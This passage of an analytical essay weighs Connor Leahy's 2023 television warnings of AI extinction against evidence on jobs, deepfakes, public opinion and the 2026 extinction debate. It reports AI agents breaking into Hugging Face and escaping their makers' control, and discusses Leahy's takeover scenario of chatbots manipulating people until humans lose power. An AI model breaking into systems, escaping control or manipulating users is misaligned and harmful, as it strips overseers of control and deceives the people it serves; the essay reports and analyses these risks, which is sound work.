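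Extinction would require far more. Agents would have to pursue an aim against determined human opposition for much longer than a few days. They would need computers that nobody could switch off, a way to keep the power stations and factories that support those computers running, and some means of killing people everywhere. After the hack, by contrast, the investigators spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done.

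The incident therefore supports Leahy's view that AI agents can escape their makers' control. It does not settle whether people would regain control of more capable agents, or whether those agents would have any reason to kill.

### Charm instead of killer robots

Leahy described the danger he expected only at the end of the panel, after Amanpour asked him about a woman in San Diego who gave up human relationships within two months of downloading the chatbot Replika. Leahy said people are fickle and have needs, while these systems are infinitely patient and very good at manipulation. He expected charm, shrewd negotiation and catfishing (deceiving someone with a false identity online) rather than "evil terminators" pouring out of a factory. He said all this would earn the companies billions of dollars "until the CEO is no longer needed".

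Schick agreed that sexual relationships with machines would get "very weird very quickly", but expected most people to treat AI like their smartphones, as something they can hardly remember living without. Lakhani said the woman's relationship with a chatbot was really with eight billion people, because the chatbot had learned from the internet.

Leahy's scenario is in one respect more believable than an army of robots, because nobody has to be defeated. Each step makes money for someone who could have stopped it, which would also make the scenario hard to recognise. A chatbot that keeps its users talking might be doing exactly what its owner's business plan requires, and from the outside this would look much like the early stages of what Leahy feared. But the scenario ends with people out of power, and he did not explain on air how it would go on to kill them. The Hugging Face hack is little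 help here, since the agents broke in rather than being handed control.

### Jobs

Amanpour played a clip of Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who said that AI would remove some jobs and create others, and that people should learn to use it as they had learned to use PCs. Leahy replied that steam engines had removed one bottleneck in production, physical energy, which made planning and invention more valuable rather than making people useless. Computers then took over calculation, which had also been a human job. But he argued that people do only a finite number of things, and that markets will favor machines if they can do all of them better and more cheaply.

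Hall accepted the point but appealed to history. Her sentence is garbled in the 2023 transcript, but in the 2025 PBS captions she says that new technology "creates more jobs than it displaces", with winners and losers in the short term. She hoped for a four-day week and more time for caring work. Schick thought it was time to consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, while Lakhani preferred government spending on lifelong education.

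Leahy's argument is valid, but much depends on the word "all". History supports Hall for machines that replace some human abilities, but no machine has yet replaced all of them. Economists would add that people can keep their jobs even when a machine is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by having the secretary type, because her own time is worth more in court. The same could hold for AI as long as computing power is scarce, but it would not guarantee a living wage, and it would matter less as computing became cheaper.

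Early employment studies found different results. Erik Brynjolfsson and two other Stanford economists reported in August 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and found almost no change in pay or hours, ruling out an average effect of more than 1%. The American result seems to fit Hall's point about short-term losers, but it could also be an early sign of what Leahy described. Both studies cover a period before AI agents could handle tasks that take a person a whole day.

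Yates (2026) suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that producing new mathematics may no longer be what limits the field. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett quotes, wants mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to a proof and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining and refereeing. Hall's history would lead us to expect this kind of new work. Leahy would presumably ask how soon AI will explain proofs better than people do.

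METR's measurements do not settle the disagreement either. METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours, a full working day, would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. The tasks it tests mostly involve software and come with clear instructions, whereas most jobs involve other people and knowledge that a newcomer lacks. The evidence so far favours Hall on total employment, but it cannot test Leahy's claim about machines that can do everything.

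### Elections and fake media

The guests disagreed least about disinformation. Hall and Lakhani gave it more prominence than Leahy did, but when Amanpour asked whether people were playing with fire, he answered "Absolutely". He said that fifteen seconds of someone's voice were enough to make a copy that could say anything, and that criminals were already doing this. Amanpour had just played a fake Joe Biden clip that the podcast *Pod Save America* had made as a joke. She followed it with a Republican advertisement that showed imaginary disasters after a Biden victory in 2024.

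They differed more on the remedy. Schick, who had followed deepfakes since 2017, called trying to detect everything made by AI a fool's errand, because most online material would soon contain some AI-generated content. She wanted honest producers to attach a cryptographic record of where each file came from. Software can compute a short code from a file and sign it, and if the file is later changed, it will no longer match the code. Schick said nobody could remove such a record, but a screenshot of a picture produces a copy without it. And as long as many genuine files have no record, a missing one doesn't prove that a file is fake.

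Lakhani still thought detection was useful, because artists and newspapers need to know when AI has copied their work. She also wanted every school to teach children to check sources. Hall, who had worked on the origins of information for most of her career, warned that the technical tools would not be ready for the 2024 elections.

In January 2024, two days before the New Hampshire primary, thousands of voters received phone calls in which a copy of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. A political consultant had commissioned the calls. Biden won the primary anyway, and journalists exposed the fake almost at once. The case supports Hall's claim that the threat was immediate, but not her stronger fear that such fakes could "really mess up" an election. Judging that would take evidence of how many people changed their vote or stayed at home because of them, not just a count of the fakes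 in circulation.

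## How his public warnings were received

No dated reaction to either broadcast from an identifiable viewer has turned up on YouTube, Reddit, X, Hacker News, LessWrong (a forum where many AI safety researchers write) or the blogs that followed AI week by week that spring. This does not show that nobody reacted, because old posts are hard to search and easy to delete, and most people who watch a current-affairs programme never write about it. Even a handful of comments would have been weak evidence of public opinion, because the people who post them are not representative of the audience.

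The closest thing to a direct response came from the other guests, such as Hall, who complained of scaremongering. There is better evidence about Leahy's public work in general, which AI safety researchers argued over that summer, and about how talk of extinction affects listeners.

### The dispute among safety researchers

In June 2023, between Leahy's May interview and the July panel, anonymous writers from the AI safety field published a long critique of his company, Conjecture. They mainly criticized the quality of its research. They did not discuss the May interview, but they also objected to how Leahy and the company spoke to outsiders.

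The critics said they were glad that more people were hearing about the risks, although they disliked how some articles based on Leahy's interviews had framed them. They saw a "reasonable risk" of Conjecture's approaches to politicians and the media being "alarmist", and thought this could make extinction risk seem less credible and spoil relationships that other safety groups might need later.

Critics who found Leahy's statements alarmist offered little evidence that anyone else could check. They had heard that Conjecture was losing goodwill among policymakers, but their sources had asked for confidentiality. They did not quote any of the statements they objected to.

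### Was he an expert?

Amanpour had introduced Leahy as "an expert". The critics objected to Conjecture presenting itself to governments in similar terms. When a reader asked what they meant by expertise, they replied that they did not rank Conjecture with leading researchers at Redwood Research, university laboratories or the alignment teams of the big AI companies, mainly because of the quality of its research.

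They also revisited Leahy's work on GPT-2. In June 2019, while still an undergraduate, he announced that he had replicated it. His model had 1.5 billion weights, as many as the largest GPT-2, but it performed worse than the smallest one. The code he used to measure its performance had a bug, and he had mixed some of the test text into the training text, which lets a model score well on passages it has already seen. He had also tested a version from halfway through training instead of the finished one.

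Leahy had publicly explained these mistakes. The critics accepted that even a partial replica was impressive for a student, but thought the episode showed a carelessness about accuracy that he had not clearly outgrown.

Broadcasters have also sometimes been careless in describing Leahy's GPT-2 project. TRT World's *Why this top AI guru thinks we might be in extinction-level trouble* introduces him as "lauded for his groundbreaking work in reverse-engineering" GPT-2. It would be fairer to say that he partly replicated the model, though TRT World may have written that line without his help.

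Critics also called him inconsistent for changing his mind about releasing language models to the public. In 2021, at EleutherAI, he argued that releasing large models would help alignment research, but by 2022 Conjecture was keeping its results private by default. There is nothing wrong with becoming more cautious as models become more powerful.

Some readers thought the critics had been unfair about Leahy's expertise. One, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, argued that someone who advises governments needs to have thought hard about the problem, understand AI in general and know the range of opinion in the field. The researcher thought Leahy did "decently well" by these standards, judging by his talks and podcasts, and said the number of people with a better claim to be experts was "closer to 10 than 100". Another reader said the critics had presented a personal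 judgment as if it were common knowledge.

For television, this defence is persuasive. Viewers need a guest who understands the subject and describes it fairly, and a long publication list doesn't guarantee either. The Berkeley researcher added that it would be bad to present views as settled when specialists disagree about them. By that standard, Leahy's record in May was mixed. He gave "quite likely" as his own opinion, but he stated as fact that nobody had any idea how AI systems work internally. The following month he conceded to Greenberg that this was an exaggeration.

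### Conjecture's reply

Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They complained that the critics wrote nothing positive about Leahy and used mistakes he had admitted as evidence against his integrity. The critics then softened some passages and made it clearer that he had acknowledged the GPT-2 errors.

Conjecture's leaders also suspected that a disagreement about strategy was "bleeding into reputational accusations". The company had criticised people in effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, for supporting OpenAI and Anthropic, and it thought OpenAI should not have released GPT-4. Its leaders wrote that anyone who wanted to slow the race should push for a ban on developing superintelligence and oppose the organisations trying to build it. The critics answered that they had concerns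 about those laboratories too, and that Conjecture's opposition to them had played no part in the critique.

Outsiders cannot establish what motivated the critics, but the argument about tone depends partly on the argument about strategy. If the laboratories are the main danger and will not stop by themselves, public pressure is an obvious way to stop them, and that may be worth losing some goodwill among insiders. An alarming interview could do more harm than good if safety will come mostly from patient work with officials and the laboratories' own staff.

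### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics outside the AI safety field had almost the opposite worry, that the warnings would work too well. At the end of May 2023, leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2023) quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who responded by accusing the "AI bros" of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from data theft, energy use and bias. *Big bang, low bar* discusses an editorial in the journal *Nature* that made a similar complaint, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks.

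Hoes and Gilardi tested this idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

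Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the first study, with 3,000 Americans, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points. The third study, with 4,800 Americans, found a similar rise of 0.25 points for catastrophe and weaker evidence of any change for immediate harm.

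The second study offers slight support for the distraction argument. Researchers asked 3,000 people in Britain and the United States how serious immediate harms would be if they happened, and those who had read the extinction headlines gave answers 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with so many tests some differences will look real by chance. After they corrected for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against a limit of 0.05). In the larger third study, the same question produced a small difference in the other direction, which could easily be chance.

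There is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about present harms, at least in the next few minutes. The experiments did not follow people for weeks, and reading a few headlines is a much weaker exposure than watching a guest tell a television anchor that humanity will quite likely die out.

They also measured individuals' worries, but much of the complaint is about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the result does not show whether extinction talk changes what regulators attend to and what funders pay for. It is easier for a person to worry about two things at once than for a parliament to pass two laws. But legislators do not always have to choose, and the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk.

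Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the anonymous critics' charge against Leahy, that alarmed warnings make the subject less credible. Testing it would require asking people whether they trusted the speaker, or the idea of extinction risk, less after hearing such a warning.

### Believing it and doing something about it

Extinction warnings may raise concern without leading anyone to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that campaigns centred on extinction have not mobilised the public in a lasting way. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the end of humanity to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommended talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

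A poll of 3,008 registered American voters fits this argument. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is a bit unfair to the voters who thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, since someone can care about a danger and still put the cost of living first. But these results give politicians little reason to expect that acting on extinction risk will win them votes.

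### Has public concern grown?

Pew Research Center (2026) has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. This is the best continuous series from before the May interview to 2026, though the question does not mention extinction. On 3 April 2023, a month before the interview, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov repeated the question that November, after both broadcasts, and YouGov (2025) gives results for two later polls.

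| Date of poll | More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | |
| April 2023 | | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | |
| November 2023 | | 43% |
| August 2024 | 51% | |
| March 2025 | | 37% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 43% |
| June 2026 | 52% | |

National polls cannot separate the effect of either of Leahy's appearances from that of other events. General concern about AI rose by 14 points in the period that contains both appearances, and Pew began its 2023 survey on 31 July, four days after the panel. In those same months, millions of people were trying ChatGPT for the first time, and the news also covered the pause letter, Altman's testimony and the statement on extinction. In the week of the May interview alone, Fortune (2023) reported warnings from Hinton and from Paul Christiano,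 who had led alignment work at OpenAI.

The audience was also too small a share of the country to measurably change a national poll. If, hypothetically, a million of the roughly 260 million American adults watched Leahy and a third of them became concerned for the first time, the national figure would rise by about 0.13 percentage points, far less than Pew's 2026 margin of error of 1.8 points. To measure the interview's effect, researchers would have had to show it to some people and not to others, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines.

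The extinction question is closer to Leahy's subject, and the share of Americans worried about extinction was slightly lower after the broadcasts than before. Neither this drop nor the Pew figures show whether he persuaded his viewers, but the drop suggests that the warnings of 2023 did not together produce lasting, widespread fear of extinction.

Since then, opinion has shifted within some groups more than the averages show. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Worry about extinction has also become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By about September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among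 conservatives.

### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Leahy is now US executive director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of superintelligence. ControlAI calls him "a leading expert on risk from advanced AI" and lists CNN among the broadcasters he has appeared on. Critics disputed that kind of description in 2023. ControlAI also says he has briefed governments, including those of the US, Britain and Canada, on extinction risk. It attributes his early prominence to EleutherAI rather than GPT-2.

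Leahy no longer runs a company that might gain from alarming publicity, which removes one reason to doubt him. But a campaign group needs its cause to seem urgent, so viewers still have reason to check what he says.

### Does "doom trolling" describe Leahy?

On 26 June 2026, Amanpour's programme broadcast an interview in which Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, attacked warnings that sound much like Leahy's. He told Hari Sreenivasan that AI companies should stop "doom trolling", his term for telling customers that the companies' own products might cause massive devastation. In the transcript from PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he names OpenAI and calls Anthropic "a big practitioner".

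Newport suggested that frightening claims make a company's technology seem important, which helps with investors, and attract engineers who already think this way. They might also bring in regulations that large companies can afford and smaller rivals cannot. But he thought the main reason for them was that people in Silicon Valley had got used to talking like this.

Newport did not mention Leahy, and most of these motives fit him badly. Conjecture was one of the small companies that heavy regulation would have hurt, and Leahy was not warning people about a product he intended to sell them. The two men also agree on a good deal. Newport rejects the idea that AI is inevitable and wants outside regulators to check it, as they do cars and dog food. Leahy made much the same point with his sandwich example. Newport also asks why anyone would build something they think could destroy us all, the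 same question Leahy put to the July panel about Altman, Amodei and Hassabis.

One part of the criticism does apply to outsiders. Newport said that people write to him who are miserable because of what they hear about AI, and a warning frightens viewers just as much when the speaker has nothing to sell. This harm is real, but it counts against a warning only if the warning is false or exaggerated, or if the listener can't act on it. Newport thinks the companies' claims are exaggerated and Leahy does not, so their disagreement is about how large the danger is.

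Newport also said that the companies had "terrified the whole country". The Pew figures give this limited support. In August 2023, half of Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI, and the share was the same in June 2026. But the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% to 71% over two years.

### The extinction debate of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

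The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, thought it might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream, which would mean Leahy's warnings had not. She suggested the agents' attack on Hugging Face had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, and that worries about jobs and data centres had made them readier to listen. Leahy had no such example in 2023. He was also an outsider, whereas Coxon had just left one of the companies he was accusing and had given up his shares in it.

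Forlini mainly criticized Coxon for being vague. He named no project that should be shut down and proposed no law, and she feared he would create more anxiety than change. The same criticism applies only partly to Leahy. He also said little on air about how AI would kill people, but he asked for specific measures, including testimony under oath and an international body to control AGI research.

Another difficulty, Axios noted, is that researchers and the public interpret probabilities differently. Researchers may use "a 10% chance of catastrophe" to express great uncertainty about a new technology, but to most people it sounds as unacceptable as a 10% chance of a plane crash. Leahy's "quite likely" avoided this misunderstanding because nobody could take it for a technical estimate, but viewers could not tell whether he meant 55% or 95%.

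Politicians responded faster than in 2023. Within days Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was arranging a briefing for other senators. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. That is far higher than any of YouGov's overall figures, but the two organisations asked different questions, so the gap cannot show how much of the concern was new.
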